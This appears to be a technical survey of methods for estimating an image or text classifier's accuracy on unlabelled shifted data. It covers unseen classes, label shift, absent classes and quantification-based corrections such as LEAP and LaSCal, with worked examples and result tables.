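Real image collections contain pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) note in *ImageNet-OOD* that the usual 1,000-class ImageNet includes "lakeside", while a larger version also includes "basin". Many photographs from the two classes look the same. If a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes labels such a photograph "lakeside", it is correct if the photograph was filed under "lakeside" and wrong if it was filed under "basin", a class absent from training.

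Replacing the missing labels with the classifier's own predictions does not help. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) explains that labels computed from the inputs carry no information beyond the inputs. The paper exempts labels from other sources, such as human raters, a second kind of measurement or outcomes that arrive later. Even a few of these would help a lot in the cluster example. If a dermatologist diagnosed 25 randomly chosen images from the cluster, the estimate of the classifier's accuracy there would have a standard deviation of at most 10 percentage points. Since the cluster is a fifth of the target, this adds at most 2 points to the uncertainty about overall accuracy.

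### Trained networks and natural shifts

Proposition 1 allows for any classifier, and its proof uses one chosen to suit the two possible labellings. Trained networks and natural shifts are much less arbitrary. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, argue that nobody picks the target's true labels to defeat the classifier. If someone did, target accuracy would be 0%, which hardly ever happens. So an estimator may work well in practice even though it cannot work in every case. They add that anyone who relies on an estimator's past results implicitly assumes that whatever made it work will also hold for the next shift.

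Garg and colleagues described one situation that meets ATC's required condition. In their simplified two-class model, one feature always indicates the class, and a second, spurious feature usually agrees with it. The shift changes how often the two features agree. A linear classifier that relies partly on the spurious feature makes mistakes only on examples where that feature is misleading, and its low-confidence predictions fall on the same examples. Mistakes and low-confidence predictions therefore rise and fall together, so ATC's threshold stays correct. But ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the target than in the source.

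Experiments only partly support the reply. Rosenfeld and Garg compared estimators on 11 collections of shifted images, including BREEDS. The table shows their results for networks that were not trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. "ATC" uses negative entropy, and DIS² is Rosenfeld and Garg's own method.

| Method | Mean estimation error (points) | Shifts with accuracy overestimated | Mean error on those shifts (points) |
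|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 88% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 83% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 70% | 8.4 |
| DIS² | 15.0 | 1% | 0.1 |

AC, DoC and ATC usually overestimate accuracy, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that the overestimates of earlier methods grow as true accuracy falls. DIS² gives up some precision to avoid overestimating. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. If a simple critic can disagree widely, the first classifier may be badly wrong, so DIS² gives a correspondingly low estimate. This estimate is a valid lower bound on accuracy, up to sampling error, if the true labels differ from the first classifier's predictions no more than the critic's predictions do.

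That assumption is easier to understand than a condition on calibration, but it can also fail. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that with more than two classes, the training objective in DIS² may not find the critic that disagrees most, even with unlimited data, so the reported accuracy can be too high. Their replacement objective found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With either objective, when the user asked for a very low failure rate, the limits failed more often than that rate allowed. Marchant and colleagues also tested targets chosen to break the limit, and concluded that the method's assumptions may not always hold in practice.

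All this evidence is closed-set. DIS² could in principle cover unseen classes, although this too is a derivation that Rosenfeld and Garg did not test. The critic only has to disagree with the classifier on the cluster, for instance by answering "mole", while still agreeing with it on the source, so it does not have to name the new class. This should be easier if the cluster lies apart from the source's melanomas in the network's features than if it lies among them. DIS² would then treat the cluster as possible errors. However, a lower limit on accuracy that holds whether the cluster is melanoma or a new class cannot exceed 68%, so it is at least 20 points too low if the cluster is melanoma.

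AC, DoC and ATC can predict accuracy on unseen classes only if the classifier's confidences differ between examples of a new class and unusual examples of a known one. If both get the same confidences, no single rule for converting confidence into accuracy will be accurate for both.

Tests of novelty detection suggest that networks do not reliably distinguish new classes from known classes whose appearance has changed. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* tested a network trained on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Standard novelty scores, including maximum softmax confidence, separated batches containing new classes from clean batches with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random pair in the right order, so 0.5 is chance.) The AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.57 when the comparison was with batches of known classes with altered colours or brightness. Yang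 and colleagues tested nine detectors on 31,807 images from 637 new classes, selected to resemble ImageNet in everything but class. Recent detectors responded more strongly to artistic renditions of known classes than to new classes at a similar visual distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) offers the explanation that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label to assign, not whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

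If confidence cannot separate the two, the unseen share could still be identifiable under assumptions about how the new class overlaps with the known ones, which a later section covers. Otherwise, an estimator could still be right on average if new classes are rare enough or make up a stable enough share of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that nine in ten clusters like the one above are unusual members of class B. The AC estimate of 86% would then be 2 points off in nine targets and 18 points off in the tenth, for a mean estimation error of 3.6 points. That would look like a good benchmark result, but the unlabelled data would not show which target had the 18-point error.

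## What happens when class proportions change or classes disappear?

When only the class proportions change (label shift), the effect on average confidence (AC) is predictable. The same algebra applies when classes disappear.

### The bias of average confidence

Let $q_j$ be the share of class $j$ in the source and $q'_j$ its share in the target. Let $a_j$ be the classifier's accuracy on members of class $j$, and $c_j$ its mean confidence on them. Under label shift, $a_j$ and $c_j$ are the same in source and target. The target's accuracy is $\sum_j q'_j a_j$ and its average confidence is $\sum_j q'_j c_j$, so AC is too high by $\sum_j q'_j (c_j - a_j)$. If AC is right on the source, the same sum with the source shares is zero, and subtracting it gives

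$$\text{AC}_T - \text{Acc}_T = \sum_j (q'_j - q_j)(c_j - a_j)$$

Each class contributes the change in its share multiplied by the classifier's overconfidence on that class. The next table shows an invented case with two classes that are equally common in the source. In the target, class 1's share falls to 10%.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Source (50/50) | Target (10/90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 55% | 75% | 59% |
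| Mean confidence | 80% | 70% | 75% | 71% |

Average confidence (AC) equals the classifier's accuracy on the source but is 12 points too high on the target. The classifier is 15 points underconfident on class 1, whose share falls by 40 points, and 15 points overconfident on class 2, whose share rises by 40 points. Each change in share adds 6 points to the bias. Accuracy falls by 16 points, but AC falls by only 4. If class 1's share had risen to 90% instead, AC would have been 12 points too low.

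The bias is zero if the class proportions stay the same or if mean confidence equals accuracy within every class. With three or more classes, it can also be zero because the classes' contributions cancel. Its size is at most the share of the target that has moved between classes (here 40%) times the difference between the largest and smallest values of $c_j - a_j$ (here 30 points).

Difference of confidences (DoC) has the same bias, even when AC is wrong on the source, because DoC subtracts the source's overconfidence. The formula also holds for average thresholded confidence (ATC) if $c_j$ is the share of class $j$'s examples above the threshold. ATC's bias can therefore be larger or smaller than AC's on the same target.

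### Calibration on the source does not remove the bias

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy among examples that have the same confidence, but the bias depends on the gap between the two within each true class. In the earlier example with a single feature $x$, the classifier was perfectly calibrated on the source, yet its mean confidence was 19.1 points below its accuracy on class 1 and 19.1 points above it on class 0. For the increase in class 1 from 50% to 80% of the examples, the formula gives $0.3 \times (-19.1) - 0.3 \times 19.1$, or −11.5 points, which was AC's error there.

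Calibration on the target would remove the bias. Kivimäki and colleagues found that the errors of AC and other confidence-based estimators often rise linearly with the calibration error. When calibration was approximately right, AC could beat more complex methods, but the best estimator depended heavily on the case. They tested binary classifiers on synthetic data under covariate shift, so these results do not cover label shift.

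Under label shift, the link can be much weaker. Suppose the classifier in the two-class case has confidence 0.81 whenever it predicts class 1 and 0.61 whenever it predicts class 2. These values reproduce the mean confidences of 80% and 70% in the table above.

| Prediction | Confidence | Share of source | Correct in source | Share of target | Correct in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 81% | 70% | 68% | 50% | 19% |
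| Class 2 | 61% | 30% | 92% | 50% | 99% |

The expected calibration error is 18 points on the source, where AC is exact, and 50 points on the target, where AC is off by 12. In both cases overconfidence in one group of predictions offsets underconfidence in the other.

### A separate correction for each predicted class

Classifiers trained on imbalanced data are often overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues explain in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022). A single temperature, offset or threshold for all classes cannot fix both problems. Li and colleagues therefore fit one for each predicted class, so that the estimated accuracy of those predictions on the source data matches their measured accuracy.

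They tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many training images as its smallest, and on the skin-lesion classifier trained on HAM10000. The table gives mean estimation errors in percentage points, with the class-specific version's error after the arrow.

| Estimator | Imbalanced CIFAR-10, corrupted | Skin lesions, six outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| AC, uncorrected | 31.3 | 20.1 |
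| Temperature scaling | 5.7 → 5.5 | 12.1 → 11.9 |
| DoC | 10.8 → 9.4 | 15.3 → 14.7 |
| ATC | 4.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 5.8 |

The paper's abstract reports an 18% improvement on skin lesions under natural shifts, where ATC's error fell from 7.1 to 5.8 points. That difference was not statistically significant with only six collections, but ATC's improvement on CIFAR-10 was significant. In their larger 2026 study of 197 shifts in three classification tasks, Li and colleagues found that class-specific versions reduced the average error from 6.64 to 5.81 points.

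Fitting a number for each class requires enough source examples of each. HAM10000 has only 115 images of dermatofibroma, and Li and colleagues kept 30% of the collection for validation, which gives about 35 dermatofibroma images in the validation set. When classes have too few examples, the 2026 paper offers a compromise in which several classes share one number.

Class-wise correction can give wrong estimates when class proportions change, although the 2026 paper also describes it as robust to label shift because it tracks performance separately for each class. It tracks performance by predicted class, and the accuracy of those predictions changes with the class proportions. In the two-class case, predictions of class 1 are right 68% of the time in the source and 19% in the target. Class-specific DoC would use the source accuracies, which are 68% for class 1 predictions and 92% for predictions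 of the other class. Each applies to half of the target's predictions, so the estimate is 80%. That is 21 points too high, while uncorrected AC is 12 points too high. An estimator needs the target's class proportions to avoid this error, and the next section covers them.

### Confidence Optimal Transport

Another approach compares the classes that a classifier predicts with the classes that should be there. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, call the predicted labels pseudo-labels. If $\hat q_j$ is the share of target examples that the classifier assigns to class $j$, the pseudo-label shift is

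$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j |\hat q_j - q'_j|$$

The classifier's error rate cannot be lower than the pseudo-label shift, which is the gap between the predicted and true class proportions. In the two-class case, the classifier assigns 50% of the target to class 1, but only 10% belongs there, so at least 40% of its predictions must be wrong. The true error rate is 41%. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lu and colleagues found that AC's estimation error rose strongly with the pseudo-label shift.

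Calculating the pseudo-label shift requires the target's true class proportions, which Lu and colleagues assume are close to the source's. Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), assigns every target example a label so that the labels occur in the source's proportions. It chooses the assignment that gives the assigned labels the highest mean probability under the classifier, and uses that mean as the accuracy estimate. (They define the method as an optimal transport problem, which gives the same number.) Without the restriction on proportions, every example would get its predicted label and the estimate would equal AC's, so COT's estimate can never be higher than AC's.

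For example, suppose a classifier tells moles from melanomas, and the source has equal numbers of both. The classifier labels eight of ten target images as moles, with confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and two as melanomas, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.80. AC gives an estimated accuracy of 84%. To match the source, COT has to label five images as melanomas, so it relabels the three mole images with the lowest confidence. It replaces their mole probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 with their melanoma probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the estimate falls to 72%.

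If half of the images really are melanomas, at least three predictions are wrong and accuracy is at most 70%, so COT is closer to the truth than AC. But if the target contains eight moles and two melanomas, all ten predictions could be right. COT would still give 72%, because it treats a real change in class proportions as a sign of errors.

COT can also miss errors. In the two-class case, the classifier assigns half of the target data to each class, which happens to match the source proportions. COT therefore relabels nothing and estimates the same 71% accuracy as AC, although the actual accuracy is 59%.

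Lu and colleagues proved that if the proportions are unchanged, COT's estimate of the error rate is at least half of the pseudo-label shift, however badly calibrated the classifier is. If the proportions change, this minimum falls by the distance between the source and target proportions, measured in the same way as the shift. In the two-class case, the minimum becomes 20% (half of 40%) minus 40%, which is below zero and so guarantees nothing.

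They also tested COTT, a variant that adds a threshold, as ATC does. It counts the examples whose assigned label has a probability below a cut-off fitted on the source. To see how much the assumption matters, they drew new class proportions at random around the original ones and resampled the targets to match. The table gives mean estimation errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

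| Target | Class proportions | AC | DoC | ATC, negative entropy | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Unchanged | 9.1 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Mildly changed | 8.7 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | Unchanged | 10.8 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | Mildly changed | 10.9 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | Unchanged | 10.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
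| ImageNet, corrupted | Mildly changed | 10.3 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

COT kept its lead over AC and DoC throughout. COTT was more sensitive on CIFAR-10, where its error more than doubled and it fell behind ATC. AC and DoC hardly changed, as the bias formula predicts when the changes in proportions are unrelated to the classifier's overconfidence on each class.

CivilComments, a set of online comments from the WILDS collection of real-world shifts, has a label shift of its own. COTT overestimated the error rate there, with an estimation error of 4.7 points, compared with 1.2 for COT, 1.5 for AC and 1.0 for DoC.

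### Long-tailed test sets

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes are common and many are rare. Deng and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the nuclear norm implicitly assumes no strong imbalance of this kind. They made long-tailed versions of ImageNet-C, in which class sizes fall off exponentially, and tested a vision transformer (ViT) on them. They set the imbalance ratio $m$, the size of the smallest class divided by the size of the largest, to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. For each score, they fitted a line relating it to accuracy on balanced targets, then checked whether the imbalanced targets lay near that line.

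The 2023 test used only the second-mildest strength of corruption. The nuclear norm held up at ratios of 0.4 and above but became inaccurate at 0.1, and ATC was more stable under strong imbalance. In 2025, Deng and colleagues compared eight scores, this time without ATC:

- AC and DoC stayed aligned with accuracy at every ratio.
- Class entropy and class transport distance, which measure only how evenly the predictions spread, did poorly at every ratio.
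- Four scores that combine confidence with dispersity became less reliable below 0.4. These were the nuclear norm, COT, information maximization (class entropy minus the average entropy of individual predictions) and SoftmaxCorr, which compares correlations between predicted classes with an expected class distribution.

Imbalance lowers the nuclear norm even when the classifier makes no mistakes. If every prediction is certain and correct, the normalised score for $k$ classes is

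$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_j \sqrt{q'_j}$$

This equals 1 when the classes are equally common. For exponential tails over 1,000 classes, it is 0.99 at $m = 0.4$, 0.97 at $m = 0.2$ and 0.95 at $m = 0.1$. Because of that drop, a line fitted on balanced targets would predict a loss of accuracy that has not occurred. Mild natural imbalance seems to do little harm, since the nuclear norm stayed close to its line on the imbalanced datasets ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and CUB-200-Paintings.

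AC and DoC did well on a test where the label-shift bias was likely to be small. Suppose $c_j - a_j$ varies across the 1,000 classes with a standard deviation of 15 points and is unrelated to a class's place in the tail. By the bias formula, AC would typically be off by only about 0.3 points at $m = 0.1$, because the contributions of so many classes nearly cancel. If the classes on which the classifier is most overconfident were also the most common, the bias could reach nearly 10 points. In a skin clinic with seven classes, one of which makes up most of the images, the contributions are much less likely to cancel.

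The choice of model also favoured AC. On balanced ImageNet-C, AC has an R² of 0.970 for ViT but only 0.543 for ConvNeXt, so the results for one ViT may not carry over to other architectures. The plots show how closely the scores follow a fitted line, but not the estimation error.

### Ranking models on imbalanced data

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the scores could rank many models on a single imbalanced target. They compared 66 models on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs in 182 classes. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between score and performance. The signs for class transport distance and COT are reversed so that higher is always better.

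| Score | iWildCam | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.912 | 0.754 |
| DoC | 0.911 | 0.880 |
| ATC | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| Class entropy | −0.415 | −0.554 |
| Class transport distance | 0.827 | −0.211 |
| Information maximization | −0.190 | 0.579 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.876 | 0.839 |
| COT | 0.864 | 0.757 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.619 | 0.964 |

Class entropy tends to rank the better models lower on both targets, probably because when a few classes dominate, a good model's predictions are concentrated in them, which lowers its score. The nuclear norm is much less affected. SoftmaxCorr does best on ImageNet-A, where it gets its expected class distribution from a separate vision-language model instead of assuming equal proportions, but it does worse than AC on iWildCam.

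Deng and colleagues scored the iWildCam models by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and gives every class equal weight, however rare it is. A model that does well on the common animals and badly on the rare ones can therefore have high accuracy and low macro-F1. So AC's correlation of 0.912 shows only that it ranked these models well by macro-F1.

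### When a class is absent

The bias formula also applies to an absent class, with its target share $q'_j$ set to zero. Suppose dermatofibroma is absent from Clinic B, but the skin-lesion classifier assigns that label to 4% of the clinic's images, with a mean confidence of 0.7. These predictions are all wrong, yet they add 2.8 percentage points to AC. DoC includes the same 2.8 points, and ATC counts any of these images above its threshold as correct. A user who knows the class is absent can at least conclude that accuracy is no higher than 96%.

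Dispersity scores can move in the wrong direction. PH2, one of the outside skin-lesion collections, has 160 moles, 40 melanomas and none of the other five classes. The next table compares two invented sets of predictions for PH2, all with confidence very close to 1. In the first, every prediction is right. In the second, the classifier assigns 50 of the moles to the five absent classes, ten to each. Class entropy is divided by its maximum, and COT uses HAM10000's class proportions.

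| | All correct | 50 moles assigned to absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| AC | 100% | 100% |
| ATC | 100% | 100% |
| COT | 78% | 82% |
| Class entropy | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.51 | 0.87 |

AC and ATC do not reflect the errors. COT, class entropy and the nuclear norm rise as accuracy falls, because the wrong predictions make the predicted class proportions closer to the source's or more even. The logit selection described earlier would rule out such predictions.

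Some published results already include targets with missing classes. Of the six outside skin-lesion collections that Li and colleagues used in 2022, only BCN contains all seven of HAM10000's classes. PH2 and VIE contain only moles and melanomas, and 99% of VIE's images are moles. The average errors reported above for these collections, 20.1 points for AC, 15.3 for DoC and 7.1 for ATC, therefore come mostly from targets with missing classes. The collections also come from different institutions, so these averages do not show how much of the error the missing classes caused.

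In the most direct test, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier trained on imbalanced CIFAR-10 to a target that contained only the two rarest of the ten classes. The mean estimation error was 27.0 points with the standard methods and 21.7 with the class-specific ones, compared with averages of 6.64 and 5.81 over the 197 shifts in the same study. If the images were also corrupted, as in the study's other CIFAR tests, the corruption may have caused some of this error.

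Class-specific correction helped here, although it made the estimate worse in the two-class case. This may be because, with ten classes, a classifier can mistake the rare classes mostly for a few common ones. Compared with the source, a larger share of its predictions would then fall in classes where it is overconfident, so the correction would lower the estimate.

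## Can estimated class proportions correct the accuracy estimate?

Under label shift, a classifier's accuracy on each class stays the same, so overall accuracy changes only with the mix of classes. A user who knew the target's class proportions could therefore estimate target accuracy by measuring accuracy on each class in the source and weighting it by that class's share of the target. This would avoid the label-shift bias of average confidence (AC). Estimating class proportions from unlabelled data is a research field called quantification.

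### From predicted counts to class proportions

The simplest method, classify and count, labels the target data with the classifier and reports the share of each label. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, explain that this method tends to inherit the classifier's bias. For example, if the classifier makes more false positives than false negatives, classify and count overestimates the share of the positive class.

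Adjusted classify and count corrects this with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to members of each class. George Forman described the method in 2008, and Lipton, Wang and Smola popularised it in machine learning ten years later as black-box shift estimation (BBSE). With two classes, it needs only two numbers from the source: the true-positive rate (tpr), which is the share of positives that the classifier labels positive, and the false-positive rate (fpr), the share of negatives that it labels positive. Label shift leaves both unchanged. If a share $q$ of the target is positive, the share $c$ that the classifier labels positive is

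$$c = q\cdot\text{tpr} + (1-q)\cdot\text{fpr}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{c-\text{fpr}}{\text{tpr}-\text{fpr}}$$

A classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 has an accuracy of 85% on a source with equal numbers of positives and negatives. If it labels 69% of the target examples positive, the share of positives in the target is (0.69 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 70%, and its accuracy there is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%.

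The method also works for the two-class case in the previous section, where AC was 12 points too high. The classifier there labelled 95% of class 1 and 45% of class 2 as class 1, and it assigned half of the target to class 1. The formula gives class 1 a share of (0.50 − 0.45)/(0.95 − 0.45), or 10%, and an accuracy estimate of 59%, both of which are correct. The calculation doesn't use the confidences, so poor calibration doesn't affect it.

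With $n$ classes, let $q_i$ be the proportion of class $i$ in the target data and $r_{ij}$ the share of class $i$ that the classifier labels $j$. The share of all examples labeled $j$ is $c_j = \sum_i q_i r_{ij}$, and solving these equations gives the class proportions. The solution is unique only if the rows of the confusion matrix are linearly independent, and if they are nearly dependent, small errors in $c_j$ can cause large errors in $q_i$. In the binary case, with a true-positive rate of 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the predicted positive share becomes an error of ten points in the estimated positive proportion.

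Each class also needs enough source examples to measure its row. The skin-lesion classifier's validation set had about 35 images of dermatofibroma. If the classifier gets 70% of such images right, an estimate of that accuracy from 35 images has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

In principle, the correction still works when a class is absent from the target. If the target in the binary example had no positives, the classifier would label 20% of it positive, the formula would return $q=0$, and the accuracy estimate would be 80%, which is correct. In a small sample, the classifier might label only 17% positive, and the formula would return a negative $q$. Software therefore usually restricts the solution to nonnegative proportions that sum to 1.

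Under label shift, we can bound a classifier's accuracy on the target without counting its predictions there. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that accuracy cannot fall below the accuracy on the worst class, which it would reach if the whole target belonged to that class. By the same reasoning, it cannot exceed the accuracy on the best class. In the binary example, accuracy must lie between 80% and 90%.

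### LEAP

Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2024), in *A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift*, extend this idea to the target's whole confusion matrix. ("Prior probability shift" is another name for label shift.) Their method is LEAP, short for Linear Equation-based Accuracy Prediction. Its unknowns are the $n^2$ shares $u_{ij}$ of target examples that belong to class $i$ and receive label $j$. Four sets of equations determine them:

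- All the shares sum to one (1 equation).
- The shares with label $j$ sum to the observed $c_j$ ($n-1$ equations).
- Within class $i$, the fraction with label $j$ is the $r_{ij}$ measured on the source ($(n-1)^2$ equations).
- The shares in class $i$ sum to its estimated proportion $q_i$ ($n-1$ equations).

Together, these give $n^2$ equations in $n^2$ unknowns. For the binary example, the solution per 100 target examples is as follows.

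| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Negative | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal, 63 + 24 = 87%. In symbols, it is

$$1 + q(2\,\text{tpr}-1) - c$$

The same table gives other measures, such as an F1 score of 0.91, while ATC and DoC would need refitting for each measure. If noise or a violated assumption makes the equations unsolvable, LEAP uses the possible table that comes closest to satisfying them.

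The proportions $q_i$ can come from any quantifier, such as adjusted classify and count. Volpi and colleagues prefer KDEy, which uses the classifier's probabilities as well as its labels. It estimates the distribution of these probabilities for each class on the source, then looks for the mixture of classes that best matches the distribution on the target.

Another option is the expectation-maximisation (EM) method of Saerens and colleagues. It uses the source proportions $q_j$ as the first estimates $\hat q'_j$ of the target proportions. It then multiplies each example's probability for class $j$ by $\hat q'_j/q_j$, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and averages them over the target to get new estimates. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Zhang and colleagues report that EM with good calibration outperformed confusion-matrix methods in earlier studies, but that it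 needs the whole probability vector to be calibrated. Their method starts with the labels of the most confident predictions and then updates the proportions one example at a time. It beat EM on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The choice of quantifier matters because LEAP's accuracy formula can magnify the quantifier's errors. If a quantifier estimated the positive share as 75% instead of 70% in the example, LEAP would estimate an accuracy of 91%. Weighting the two class accuracies by the same wrong proportions would give 87.5%. LEAP is more sensitive because it calculates the false positives by subtracting the true positives from the 69 positive labels.

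### How well LEAP works

Volpi and colleagues tested LEAP on 29 two-class datasets from the public UCI repository, each with 150 to 5,473 examples. They held out 30% of each dataset and drew 1,000 test sets of 100 items from that portion, choosing the share of positive items in each set at random between 0 and 100%. Each class's items always came from the same pool, so the test sets differed from the source only by label shift.

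The table gives mean estimation errors in percentage points. "Source accuracy" means reporting the uncorrected accuracy measured on the source. DoC here is the regression version, not the plain formula.

| Classifier | Source accuracy | ATC | DoC, regression | LEAP, adjusted counts | LEAP, KDEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.8 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.2 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
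| Support vector machine | 17.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Neural network | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

LEAP with KDEy has the lowest average error for every classifier, but its lead over DoC is at most 1.3 points. DoC had the lowest error on more datasets for nearest neighbours (13 against 7) and for the neural network (8 against 7). Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. On 100 random items, the accuracy of a classifier that is right 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 4 points, so even an estimate of exactly 80% would be off by about 3 points on average.

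With adjusted counts, LEAP's error for the support vector machine was the same 25.2 points on each of five datasets, probably because the classifier gave every item the same label. Its accuracy on a test set is then that class's share, which varies evenly from 0 to 100% across test sets, and the counts contain no information about it. A constant guess of 50% would be off by 25 points on average. On one of these datasets, KDEy reduced the error to 1.9 points, since the classifier's probabilities can still differ between classes when its labels do not. On another, KDEy was no better than the counts.

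The results above are for two classes. In preliminary tests on 21 datasets with more classes, Volpi and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the methods, including uncorrected source accuracy. They suggest that having more classes makes the problem too hard for differences between the methods to show. For a seven-class skin-lesion classifier, LEAP's derivation still holds under label shift, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to outperform the other methods in practice.

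### Calibration as another route

Correcting the confidences should lead to the same answer as correcting the class proportions. The equivalence proofs by Moreo, mentioned earlier, show how to convert between calibration, class proportions and accuracy when there are two classes:

- The average calibrated probability of the positive class is the positive share.
- To get accuracy from a calibrator, split the target by predicted label, calibrate each part separately, and average the probabilities of the predicted labels.
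- To get a calibrator from a quantifier, take all the examples with the same score and ask the quantifier for their positive share. That share is the calibrated probability for the score.

The proofs assume perfect methods that work on any subset of the target. A real quantifier that relies on scores cannot distinguish the classes in a group where every score is the same, so Moreo's practical versions put similar scores into bins.

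In the binary example, 82% of the classifier's positive predictions and 89% of its negative predictions are right on the source. If these are also its confidences, it is calibrated on the source, and AC on the target is 0.69 × 82% + 0.31 × 89%, or about 84%. On the target, 63 of the 69 positive predictions are right (91%), but only 24 of the 31 negative ones are (77%). Correcting the confidences to these values and averaging them over the target gives 87%, the same as LEAP.

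Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use estimated class proportions to calibrate a classifier for a target without labels. They first estimate a weight $\omega_j = q'_j/q_j$ for each class, the ratio of its target share to its source share. Under label shift, the probability that a target example with score $z$ for class $j$ really belongs to that class is

$$p_t(j \mid z) = \frac{\omega_j\, p_s(z, j)}{p_t(z)}$$

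Estimating the numerator requires labelled source examples, but the denominator requires only unlabelled target examples. In the example, the positive class has a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and 45% of source examples are positives that the classifier labels positive, so the formula gives 1.4 × 0.45/0.69, or 91%. LaSCal compares such probabilities with the classifier's scores to estimate the calibration error on the target, then chooses the temperature that minimizes this error.

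Popordanoska and colleagues tested LaSCal on target data with equal class proportions after training on data with unequal ones. The table gives calibration errors, not percentage points of accuracy, summed over the classes and averaged over four models. The Amazon dataset contains product reviews rated one to five stars. The best competing method varies from row to row.

| Target | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling on the source | Best competing method | LaSCal |
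|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam, 20 classes | 19.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

LaSCal is far ahead only on CIFAR-100. The expected calibration error of the predicted label is more relevant to accuracy estimation, because AC's error cannot exceed it. For one Amazon model, this calibration error was 19.1 points without calibration, 3.5 after temperature scaling on the source and 2.8 with LaSCal.

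LaSCal assumes label shift, reliable class weights and enough data. Popordanoska and colleagues found 4,000 examples sufficient in one of their tests, but with 1,000 the estimated calibration error was too high. Because LaSCal uses a single temperature, it cannot both raise the confidence of positive labels from 82% to 91% and lower that of negative labels from 89% to 77% in the binary example.

### Which methods won under which shift

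Moreo compared methods from all three fields as accuracy estimators, including LaSCal with a separate calibration for each predicted label. For label shift, he used ten UCI datasets and four types of classifier, with 100 test sets of 250 examples for each combination of dataset and classifier. For covariate shift, he trained language models on one of three collections of reviews (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp) and tested them on mixtures of that collection and another, with the other making up from 0 to 100% of the mixture. The table shows average ranks, where lower is better.

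| Method | Label shift (11 methods) | Covariate shift (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP with KDEy | 4.05 | 6.13 |
| DoC, regression | 4.17 | 4.70 |
| ATC | 5.65 | 5.03 |
| LaSCal, adapted | 6.20 | 6.40 |
| Source accuracy | 7.15 | 6.18 |
| Probabilistic classify and count, adapted | not tested | 5.15 |

Under label shift, LEAP had the lowest average estimation error across the 40 combinations of dataset and classifier, at 4.7 points, compared with 4.8 for DoC and 7.9 for ATC. LEAP's error stayed stable as the shift grew, while DoC's increased. LEAP could still fail badly, with an error of 32.5 points for a naive Bayes classifier on one dataset, where ATC's was 15.9.

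Under covariate shift, DoC, ATC and the adapted version of probabilistic classify and count performed best, with no significant difference between them. The adapted version averages the probability of the predicted label, so it is arithmetically the same as AC. LEAP was no better than reporting the source accuracy. All three review collections contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so LEAP had no change in class proportions to correct. Replacing its quantifier, KDEy, with one better suited to covariate shift made LEAP worse.

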